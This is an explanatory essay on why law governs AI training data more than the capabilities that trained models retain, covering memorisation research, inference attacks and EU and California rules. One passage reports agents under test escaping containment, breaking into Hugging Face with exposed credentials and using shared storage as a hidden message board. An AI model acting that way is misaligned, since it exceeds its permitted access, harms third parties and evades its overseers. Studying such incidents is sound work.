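# Overseeing the capabilities that AI models retain after lawful training

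## What remains in a model after its training data are gone?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. To set them, a developer collects data, which may be web pages, books, photographs or hospital records, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the model does some task well, such as continuing a text or drawing a picture from a caption. When training ends, the developer has a finished file of weights and can delete all the data without changing how the model works.

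Most of the rules that bear on training govern ingestion, meaning the collection of data and their use in training until the weights are finished. Far fewer rules govern what the finished model can do or how long anyone may keep it. A company can lawfully collect and use its data, delete them on schedule, and still hold a model that can write software, reason about chemistry or recite a novel. Whether and how anyone should oversee what remains depends first on what it consists of.

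### How training turns data into weights

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI, a company behind the image-generating model Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Technical experts for the two sides agreed on an unusually plain description of training. The judge set it out in her November 2025 judgment, which The National Archives publishes.

The procedure takes a training image, converts it into a compressed form and adds random noise. The network then predicts the noise from the noisy image and its caption. At first it does this badly. For each weight, the procedure calculates the small change that would have improved the prediction. It sums these changes over a small group of images (a batch), moves the weights one step in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through all the images is an epoch, and training may run for several. Training a language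 model follows a similar loop, but the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

A single image has little effect on the weights, because its influence is combined with that of every other image in the batch, and those may shift the weights in other directions. When many images share a pattern, they move the weights steadily in one direction. By the end of training, the weights mostly reflect what the examples have in common, with traces of some particular examples.

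The weights contain no link back to the dataset. The judge noted that a trained network can run without any training data. Deleting the dataset therefore leaves the model unchanged. Changing the model requires changing its weights, either by training again or by machine unlearning, which attempts to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain material.

### Content, inferences and capabilities

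A hypothetical case helps distinguish the things a model may keep. Suppose a developer trains a model only on published scientific papers, each harmless on its own and lawful for anyone to read. The developer then deletes its copies of the papers.

The model may hold retained content, meaning specific training material that a user can extract, such as the exact text of a much-quoted abstract. It may also let users infer facts about people. A medical case report leaves out the patient's name, for instance, but a model with enough surrounding detail in its weights might help someone identify the patient. The model will also have retained capabilities, which are what it can do because of its training as a whole. It might draw on thousands of papers to plan an experiment or find the fault in a failed one, though no single paper contains that skill.

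Someone seeking a remedy for retained text or personal information can identify the material at issue, such as a publisher's passage or a fact about a patient. This is not possible for a capability such as planning experiments, because the model did not learn it from any single sentence.

### What 64,000 to 1 proves about copying

The Getty judgment also includes evidence on retained content from Professor Brox, an expert witness for Stability, who compared the size of the training material with the size of the model. LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to captioned images, comes to about 220 terabytes once the images are downloaded. The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 fit into a file of 3.44 gigabytes, so the downloaded dataset is about 64,000 times the size of the weights file.

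That figure is somewhat too favorable to Stability, because the developers trained on subsets of LAION-5B that together held about 3 billion of its 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. If the images in the subsets were of average size, the ratio falls to about 33,000 to 1. The argument still holds, because 3.44 gigabytes spread over 3 billion images is little more than one byte each, the space a computer uses for a single letter. Nobody can compress 3 billion different photographs to a byte each and recover them, so the weights cannot be an archive of the training set.

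An average of one byte per image does not show how much the model kept of any one photograph. It could have kept nothing of nearly every image and full copies of a few. At the average file size in LAION-5B, roughly 38 kilobytes, 3.44 gigabytes would hold about 90,000 images, so there is room in principle for many copies. The experts on both sides accepted that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and, at the same time, some for individual examples. They presumed that duplication in the training data is the main cause of memorisation. They also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to a training image, and that it sometimes draws a distorted Getty watermark because it trained on images that carried one.

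Getty did not argue that the model's weights contained any of its photographs, so the court never had to check the weights for a particular picture. The judge concluded that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. That conclusion decided a point of law, and Getty has had leave to appeal it since December 2025, according to the law firm CMS.

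An image model can be tens of thousands of times smaller than its training set and still draw almost anything on request, so it must hold something more general than pictures. Its small size is therefore no reason to worry less about what it can do.

### How much text a model memorises

For language models, researchers have tried to measure the storage space directly. The difficulty is that a model can output a sentence without having stored it. Asked for 2 to the power of 100, it may print the right 31 digits because it can do the arithmetic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, get round this with a definition based on compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that, with the model to hand, one can write the text down in fewer bits. They then take away whatever a good general model of the same sort of data would have predicted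 anyway:

$$\text{mem}_U(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat{\theta})$$

Here *H* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the text *x*, θ is a reference model that represents general knowledge of such data, and θ̂ is the tested model. The remainder is the information the tested model holds about that particular text, which they call unintended memorisation.

One study measured how much models can memorise by training them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can store information about them only by memorising it. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (here, a single weight). Doubling each weight's numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less about particular samples as they began to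 learn reusable patterns instead.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to larger models is an extrapolation. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

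Estimates of capacity vary with the experimental set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same general method with random labels and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and reports 2 bits per parameter in one case, but notes that the true capacity may be higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range across earlier studies at 2 to 4. These estimates vary fivefold, which is too much to treat 3.6 as a constant. But even 4 bits per parameter leaves room for only a small fraction of a modern training set.

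The amount of training text that models memorise varies widely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the words before it, would reproduce it exactly at least once in a thousand tries.

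Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised on average perhaps 0.6% of the passages that researchers sampled from Books3. A defendant in a copyright case could cite that figure, but the same model had memorised effectively all of *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got it to produce a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by a writer who sued Meta, the share was below 0.4% in every model and at every probability level they reported. Most of the 200 books had similarly low shares.

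To check whether a good language model might simply guess how a page continues, Cooper and colleagues tested books published in 2025, after Meta had finished gathering the training data for Llama 3.1. They found no memorized text except copyright notices and well-known quotations. Their threshold for counting text as memorized is strict, so the results probably understate how much the models hold.

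Part of the unevenness comes from the books. Models from several companies have memorised passages that people quote all over the internet. Removing exact duplicates from the training data would not fully prevent this, because models can also piece together a memory from passages that only overlap or resemble one another, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). The rest comes from choices in training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, whereas models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Because memorisation depends on both the book and the model, someone has to test a particular model to find out whether it has memorised a particular author's book.

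### What a model gives away about people

A model can reveal facts about people even when, unlike with retained content, there is no original to compare with its output. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis from Truth Audit Labs in Delhi, describes two ways this happens. In membership inference, someone who already has a person's record measures how confidently the model responds to it to estimate whether the record was in the training data. If the developer built the model from hospital records, learning that the record was included reveals that the person was a patient there. In attribute inference, someone uses the model to deduce a fact that the data never stated, such as a health condition. This is hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary ability to generalise, and therefore hard to prove.

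Morris and colleagues found that membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in the training data, gets harder as the dataset grows and easier as the model grows. They predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for it to work reliably on an average item. By the same relationship, a specialised model trained on one hospital's records would be more exposed to membership inference than a general chatbot.

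KC and colleagues focus mainly on a different kind of injury, which they call compositional privacy harm. It occurs when each step in a chain is lawful by itself, each step is necessary to the outcome, and the chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where someone shared it, against that setting's norms and with a real effect on the person.

Their example is a cancer survivor who has a right under national law to keep her past diagnosis from insurers. She switches on a chatbot's memory feature and tells the chatbot that she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software reads the form and rates her as a higher risk. The two companies exchanged nothing except the form she sent, yet the law failed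 to protect her. A reviewer who examined any one step would have found nothing wrong.

KC and colleagues consider the objection that when the chatbot uses something emotional that a user confided to fill in an insurance form, it already breaks the rule that data should serve only the purpose for which a company collected them. They reply that this objection works only if the law ties purposes to the setting in which someone spoke, which European data protection law does not require. They offer legal argument but no experiments, and they leave open which chains do the most damage in practice.

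The example also relies on a memory feature, which stores notes outside the weights. A user can usually open and delete these notes, but she has no comparable place to look for information in the weights. The insurance case is therefore weak evidence about what weights retain. It does share a problem with the model trained on published papers. In both cases, a series of acceptable parts, whether steps or papers, adds up to a result that no check on the parts would catch.

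### Facts that no document stated

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran early and still instructive tests of whether a model can piece together a fact from hints scattered across its training data. They were worried that a developer might remove every statement of a dangerous fact from the data and still leave hints of it in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

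Their best-known test used geography. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of data. The new data gave only distances and directions between known cities and hidden cities, which had invented labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all more than 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. The data included about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. Afterwards the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people commonly ate there. The model could answer that it was Paris, in France, though the new data had named neither. In a similar test, models that had seen only the results of individual coin tosses could state whether a coin was biased.

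The researchers also placed up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, without letting the model reason step by step. This essentially failed on the city task. The model had therefore most likely combined the information during training, inside its weights, where no one could observe the process.

The results were patchy. The models failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another test, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-4. Treutlein and colleagues left open how far the effect would extend to more complicated facts. Thousands of examples that all relate to one city are also a much stronger signal than a few hints in a library.

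Later studies have done more to extend the finding than to test that limit. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training data to infer what explains examples it sees later. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a simple earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on the statement that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they then addressed the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

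In some of the newer, odder results, training on a narrow subject changed a model's behavior more broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as though it were living in that century. A person checking those names for objectionable content would have found none. Other researchers trained models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure computer code or risky financial advice, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

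The evidence suggests that training can put into a model's weights a conclusion that no single document contains, and that reading the documents one at a time is a poor way to foresee it. No model in these experiments derived a dangerous scientific result from harmless papers. But the developer of the published-papers model could not rule this out by showing that each paper is harmless, and would have to test the model.

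### Why a capability lasts, and why it does not stay the same

Weights are an ordinary computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. The university group that developed Stable Diffusion with Stability's support put the first versions online in August 2022. By mid-October, people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times, according to a company press release mentioned in the judgment at The National Archives. Each copy can run offline on its owner's machine. Stability later stopped offering versions 1 and 2 through its online platform for developers, but this did not affect the copies people had already downloaded. Stability can still withdraw version 1.6 because it never published that version's weights.

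Download numbers for language models are no smaller. Cooper and colleagues counted 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in May 2025, long after interest in the model had peaked.

A capability can also move to a model with different weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This passes on some of the first model's abilities without copying its weights or requiring its original training data. In the Getty judgment, for example, Stability's documentation describes SD XL Turbo, an image model from 2023, as a distilled version of SD XL 1.0. That documentation records how the company trained its earlier models, but not the models in this series. Someone who distilled the published-papers model could pass on part of its skill at planning experiments to a successor without using any of the papers. Deleting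 the papers and the first model would not remove that skill from the successor.

A model's capabilities can outlast its training data, but what a given set of weights can do also depends on the prompts and tools people use with it. Prompts alone make a large difference. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B short passages of *Beloved*, they could recover about 12.5% of the novel, and with longer passages they could recover nearly 80% from the same weights. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A low score may only mean that they did too little of it.

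Further training can unintentionally bring out material that a model retains. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models, including commercial ones, on one author's books made them reproduce memorised text by unrelated authors.

Tools can also extend a model's reach by giving it information that isn't in its weights. KC and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools. The agents got past their containment measures, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems with login details they had found in public view. They also left notes in shared file storage, where agents on other tasks found them and used the storage as a message board. The login details and the notes were never in the weights. Likewise, a customer who connects the published-papers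 model to a search engine and a laboratory's own records a year after its release will be running a more capable system than the one its developer tested.

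## Why has regulation concentrated on the data that go in?

Suppose the developer of the published-papers model is a Dublin company that sells it in the European Union and California and follows every rule on data. The company collects the papers in winter, trains the model in spring, releases it in summer, deletes the papers in autumn and keeps selling the model for five years. Nearly all the data-use rules it must follow (the laws and contracts governing which data it may collect and for what purposes) apply before that first autumn.

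### One dataset, and five years of the model

Downloading a paper makes a copy of it, and in the EU a copy normally needs the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts or data to find patterns. The exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out in a machine-readable form (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). US courts instead weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair, and Japan permits copying for information analysis unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. A licence or a website's terms may forbid what copyright law allows, so the developer checks those too.

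The directive lets the company keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. It defines mining by its output, information such as patterns, trends and correlations, but sets no condition on how anyone uses that information.

The papers also contain personal data, such as authors' names and case reports that might identify a patient. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the company needs a lawful basis for handling these data. Developers often rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. The company must also specify a purpose, keep to it, and hold data that identify people no longer than the purpose requires. Health details need a further exception, because the GDPR generally forbids processing them.

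EU governments want the GDPR to name legitimate interest expressly as a legal basis for developing and running AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, describes the text they agreed on 21 October 2026. Under it, a training set could contain health details and other sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The text is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities think the clause on legitimate interest is unnecessary because they have already confirmed that this basis can cover training. The duty to keep sensitive data out of outputs is more novel, since it would still apply once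 the data are in the finished model. But it concerns retained content and would not apply to a skill such as planning experiments.

People have a right to object to the company processing their data on this basis. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary on the reform, calls that right largely theoretical once a model has been trained on the data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution.

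When a company releases a general-purpose model, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires it to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the kinds of data and the main sources, including the web domains the developer scraped most heavily. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires a similar disclosure for generative AI systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics the disclosure must cover, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they hold, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law took effect in January 2026 and also covers systems released since January 2022, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes.

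In autumn the company no longer needs the papers and deletes them. For the next five years, the data-use rules apply only in a few situations. The GDPR covers any personal data that customers type in. An output that reproduces a paper or reveals a patient's private information may lead to a legal claim. If the company fine-tunes the model and materially changes its performance, it owes California a new summary. A customer who connects the model to a laboratory's records for its own staff owes no summary, because it collects no training data and offers nothing to the public. None of these rules limits how long the company may keep the weights or requires it to find out whether the model has dangerous capabilities. A few recent laws do require tests of the most capable models, but regulation still concentrates on the data that go in.

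### Deletion duties that end with the data

Several provisions of the AI Act require developers to delete data, and reading them shows whether the drafters also addressed the model that remains afterward.

Article 10(5) used to let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this rule to a new Article 4a in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the rule now covers all AI systems and models but still requires that the processing be strictly necessary. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full wording. Developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article contains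 no rule about the corrected model, although producing that model is the purpose of the processing.

Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under an authority's supervision. There they may reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose, provided the system serves a public interest such as detecting disease. They must keep the data isolated and delete them when they leave the sandbox or the retention period ends. They must also keep a complete description of how they trained and tested the system. Again, there is no condition on the trained system. Similarly, under Article 60(5), someone who withdraws from a real-world test can have her data deleted at once, but her withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out.

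If a model's weights can count as personal data, which is disputed, a duty to delete personal data might extend to them. Even then, the duty would cover only what the weights hold about people, not the model's skill at detecting disease.

In one case, the Act does require the deletion of more than the data. Police who urgently need live facial recognition may start using it before they have authorisation, but if the authority then refuses, they must stop and delete all the data along with "the results and outputs of that use". By contrast, the Act lets whoever makes something from lawful inputs keep it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the refusal makes the police's use improper, whereas the bias correction and the sandbox training were lawful throughout.

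### Does disclosing the data change the model?

A developer that has to describe its training data in public might choose the data more carefully, which would change the model too. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, doubt that this happens often.

They find that the laws require the wrong level of detail. To learn whether a model was trained on her records, a person needs to be able to search the dataset for them, and no current law lets her do so. Under California's AB 2013, she can learn only whether the data include personal information. The bill was somewhat stronger at first. After opponents objected that it threatened trade secrets and used vague definitions, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", accepted general ranges instead of exact counts, and limited the law to generative AI.

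Enforcement is weak as well. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, though California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law, according to Popular AI. Penalties would probably come under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps them at $2,500 per violation. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But a developer that discloses fully also gives evidence to people who might sue it over copyright or privacy, so it may risk less by publishing a vague summary.

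The first summaries support much of this. OpenAI posted a short document that lists public data, data from partners, users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it acknowledges that some datasets include personal information and may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the three summaries specific enough to protect anyone's data or to change how the companies train their models.

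Their most important point for retained capabilities is that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer with an unrepresentative dataset can compensate by giving some examples more weight during training, and a developer with a representative one can still end up with a biased model. Some of the choices that affect bias are made in designing the training algorithm, which no disclosure law covers. Customers cannot do much either, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, and a buyer who dislikes the practice has few alternatives.

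Much of this rests on analogy, mainly with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues wrote within weeks of AB 2013 taking effect and do not compare models built before and after a disclosure law, which would be the direct test. But their argument about weighting does not depend on food labels and would hold even if every summary were complete and accurate.

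### A law built for records

One explanation for the focus on data is historical. In 1973 *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report by a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed a code of fair information practices. Under the code, nobody should keep a secret system of records about people. People should be able to see and correct their records, and to stop an organisation from using information obtained for one purpose for another. Record keepers should make sure that the records are reliable and guard against misuse. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a longer list of principles in 1980. The GDPR follows the same tradition.

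All these rights depend on a record that somebody can open and read. Lawyers trained on them will naturally look to the dataset, which consists of records, before the weights, which do not look like records. The tradition also discourages special treatment for any one technology. When EU governments discussed exceptions to the GDPR for AI, Latvia objected, in comments circulated within the Council of the EU, that an exception for a single technology would undermine the law's neutrality between technologies. Latvia was objecting to looser rules for AI, but its argument would apply equally to a stricter rule for AI models alone.

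This history explains the vocabulary of privacy law better than it explains the overall focus on the data that go in, for two reasons. First, privacy law has always included rules on use: the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits the purposes for which anyone may obtain a credit report, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. Second, copyright law does not derive from the 1973 code, yet it focuses just as heavily on the data that go in.

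### Copies, persons and claimants

Copyright and privacy law both start from something particular, either a work that someone copied or a person whose data someone handled. Utsunomiya and colleagues take this idea to its limit by treating infringement as complete at the moment of copying, which they label *t* = 0. They compare a developer who later deletes a pirated dataset to a thief who returns stolen goods. Deleting or filtering the data may reduce what the developer owes, but it cannot undo the infringement.

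Their premise that unlicensed training infringes copyright goes further than some courts have. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case they rely on, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated ones was not. But suppose they are right that only the copying at *t* = 0 matters. If the Dublin company's copying was lawful then, a rule that is strict about unlawful copying would give courts no later occasion to examine its model under copyright law, unless the weights themselves count as a copy.

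Copying also happens on a particular date, and there is an identifiable defendant and someone with a grievance. Getty Images could sue Stability AI over photographs that Getty owned. When a model becomes good at planning experiments, no particular person can sue, because the people it might harm are unknown until the harm occurs. This largely explains why courts have mostly dealt with data.

This theory explains what legislatures do less well. They regulate medicines and nuclear reactors before anyone is hurt, and they give the work to agencies that can act without waiting for a claimant. Claimants are also in a weaker position than the theory assumes. Popular AI describes an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings. The summary that California requires may tell her the source of a dataset and when it was collected, but it need not include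 a searchable list of works. She may therefore never learn whether her drawing was copied, even though any copying happened on a particular date.

### Secrets made of public parts

American secrecy rules show that law can govern an aggregate, contrary to a bolder version of the same explanation, which holds that a legal rule needs an individual item to attach to. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for secrecy and that the items do not reveal separately. For example, a list of fuel deliveries might show where a military unit is about to move, even though each entry is harmless on its own.

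That condition also fits the hidden-city experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, since no single distance in the training data gave the city away.

Courts have reasoned in the same way about privacy. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists even though the entries in such records come from public sources. The Court saw a large difference between papers scattered across courthouses and a computerised summary in one place.

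Law can therefore govern aggregates, but only under conditions that a model rarely meets. An official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, so somebody must already have seen what the compilation reveals. With a model, someone has to test it first, because nobody can tell what it would reveal by inspecting its weights. The order also covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. It excludes basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, and that exclusion would probably cover most of the Dublin company's papers.

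In 1979 the government tried to restrain a private compilation by obtaining an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had pieced the design together from unclassified material and interviews. The judge was willing to treat the assembled article as more dangerous than its sources, but six months later a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The restraint failed because other people could assemble and print the same thing, and the same difficulty arises with any model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

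### Who pressed for which rules

The influence of organised rightsholders explains the copyright provisions well but hardly explains the other rules on data. Publishers, record companies and photograph agencies have lawyers and catalogues of what they own, and their influence is clear in the AI Act. According to its preamble, the training-data summary is meant partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. In California, according to Shen and colleagues, a legislative committee backed AB 2013 on the grounds that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what an AI product had learned from. The California Labor Federation joined later because it was concerned that employers would use AI to hire and assess workers. The GDPR's limits on data predate the dispute over AI and copyright.

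Developers have lobbied too, and two California bills allow a rough comparison of how data rules and capability rules fared. On 28 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013, a bill on training data. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, without considering whether they were being used in risky settings. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of lobbying, because it covers only two bills and the vetoed one was much more demanding. Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models a year later.

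Industry fights data rules as well. xAI sued to stop AB 2013 and told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and "gut the AI industry", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013's passage through the legislature suggests that industry resistance does more to weaken rules than to steer them towards data.

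Concern for research has had a clearer effect on the law. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The GDPR relaxes some duties for research but has no such general exemption. A laboratory in Dublin that handles personal data is therefore subject to data law from the start, while a model that never leaves the laboratory is largely outside the AI Act, however capable it is. Of all the explanations, this one comes closest to accounting for why data rules start to apply earlier than model rules.

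### Capabilities are hard to measure, and so are data

Legislators may reasonably hesitate to regulate something that nobody can measure well. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares a model with others and sets no fixed level of skill. Test results also depend on how much the testers do to elicit a model's capabilities.

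But lawmakers have regulated the data even though they cannot measure them either. Shen and colleagues consider it extremely hard to verify a summary of training data by examining only the trained model, and they find that government agencies have few people who could try. A regulator with access to the dataset could check the summary more easily, but only while the dataset exists. In the second year of the Dublin company's sales, an inspector could still test the model but could no longer open any of the papers. If lawmakers had chosen what to regulate by how easy it was to check, they might well have concentrated on the model.

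Legislators can also write rules about capability when they are determined to. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The developer need not have intended either result. The ban applies if the system's features, including its capabilities, make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This test concerns what a system can do, and the harm is easy to recognise. Skill at planning experiments would be much harder to define, because the same skill helps both cancer researchers and poisoners. Difficulty of measurement is probably a better explanation for why capability rules are narrow than for why there were so few for so long.

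### Collection or use

Privacy scholars debated whether the law should restrict data collection long before people worried about what language models could do. In May 2014 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, published *Big Data and Privacy*. It recommended that policy focus more on the actual uses of data, meaning specific events that can harm or benefit somebody, and less on their collection and analysis. Sensors and online services gather data all the time, few people read the notices they consent to, and combining harmless datasets can reveal unexpected things. The advisers thought that rules restricting the collection, storage or analysis of data, regardless of how the data are used, would not keep up with technology and would require severe and economically damaging measures to enforce.

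Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, had answered this argument a year earlier in *Why Collection Matters*. They argued that even if a company does nothing with the data it holds, the data can leak, employees can misuse them, governments can demand them, and the company can later decide to use them for something new. People may also behave more cautiously when they know that a company holds their data. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Slate* in 2014 that regulating only use would amount to deregulation, because companies could collect everything and would have great influence over which uses counted as legitimate.

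Daniel Solove, of George Washington University, later also argued for regulating use, and centred his case on inference. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that extra protection for sensitive categories of data cannot work, because algorithms can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. He wants the law to respond instead to use, harm and risk. But he still objects to some collection. In *The Great Scrape*, he and Woodrow Hartzog argue that gathering personal data from the web on a large scale, as AI developers do, conflicts with nearly every main principle of privacy law.

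The Dublin company's model in its third year fits none of these positions well. The data were collected lawfully, and collection ended long ago. While the weights sit on a server between customers, nobody is using the model, so a rule about use has nothing to apply to. The President's advisers would presumably have left the company alone, since a trained model is a product of analysis and nothing has yet happened to anyone. Brookman and Hans describe its situation better, because a thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse them, and a new owner could turn them to another purpose. But their remedy was to collect less data, which is impossible by the third year and would have seemed pointless during collection, when every paper was harmless. Solove's emphasis on risk could in principle cover a model before anyone misuses it, but he developed it to protect people from what others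 do with data about them, and a model trained on chemistry papers may threaten people about whom it holds no data.

Defenders of use rules can reasonably reply that most of what a model can do harms nobody. A law against holding general skills would prohibit a great deal of valuable software, and punishing misuse would be fairer and simpler. This argument is weaker where a single misuse could be very serious, or where copies have spread too far for anyone to recall them, because a use rule then takes effect only after the damage.

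American law on dangerous pathogens once had a similar gap. Rules made under a 1996 statute required laboratories to register if they shipped or received listed agents such as anthrax, but not if they only kept them. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required laboratories that possessed listed agents to register too, even if they had acquired them lawfully. The government could list the agents by name, which is harder with skills that a model learns in training.

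## When does the law treat the model itself as holding the data?

The GDPR counts storage as processing, so anyone who keeps personal data needs a lawful basis and a purpose for as long as they keep it. If a model's weights were personal data, the Dublin company would need both throughout its five years of sales, long after it had deleted the papers. Copyright law could apply similarly, because an owner can object to people who distribute an unlawful copy as well as to whoever made it. Both arguments depend on what the weights contain, and regulators and courts have disagreed about that.

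### Rights that depend on a security flaw

In *Algorithms that remember*, written just after the GDPR took effect, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) found a gap in the law. It governed the training of a model and, to a lesser extent, the decisions people later made with one, but no data protection duty applied after a developer had built a model and before anyone had decided how to use it. Companies had a reason to exploit this gap because the law made it much harder to sell personal data than to sell or rent out a model trained on them.

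Veale and colleagues tried to close the gap with two kinds of attack. In both, the attacker has a list of people, with a few facts about each, and access to a model trained on somebody else's records, which include some of the people on the list. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to recover further facts about those people from the training data. The results may contain errors, but they are more accurate than anything the attacker could use the model to guess about people outside the training data. Membership inference reveals only which people on the list were in the training set.

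Researchers had already derived personal information from trained models in experiments. One group used a model that chose doses of an anticoagulant, along with some demographic details, to infer patients' genetic markers, though at least one critic denied that this breached anyone's privacy. Another group reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system, and skilled crowdworkers could then pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

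Veale and colleagues argue that a model open to inversion is like pseudonymised data, meaning records whose holder has removed the identifying details and keeps them somewhere else. Such records remain personal data under the GDPR because someone with those details can still connect them to people. In the analogy, the attacker's list corresponds to the identifying details. It does not matter if different organisations hold the model and the list. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that data can be personal even when somebody else has the extra information needed to identify the person.

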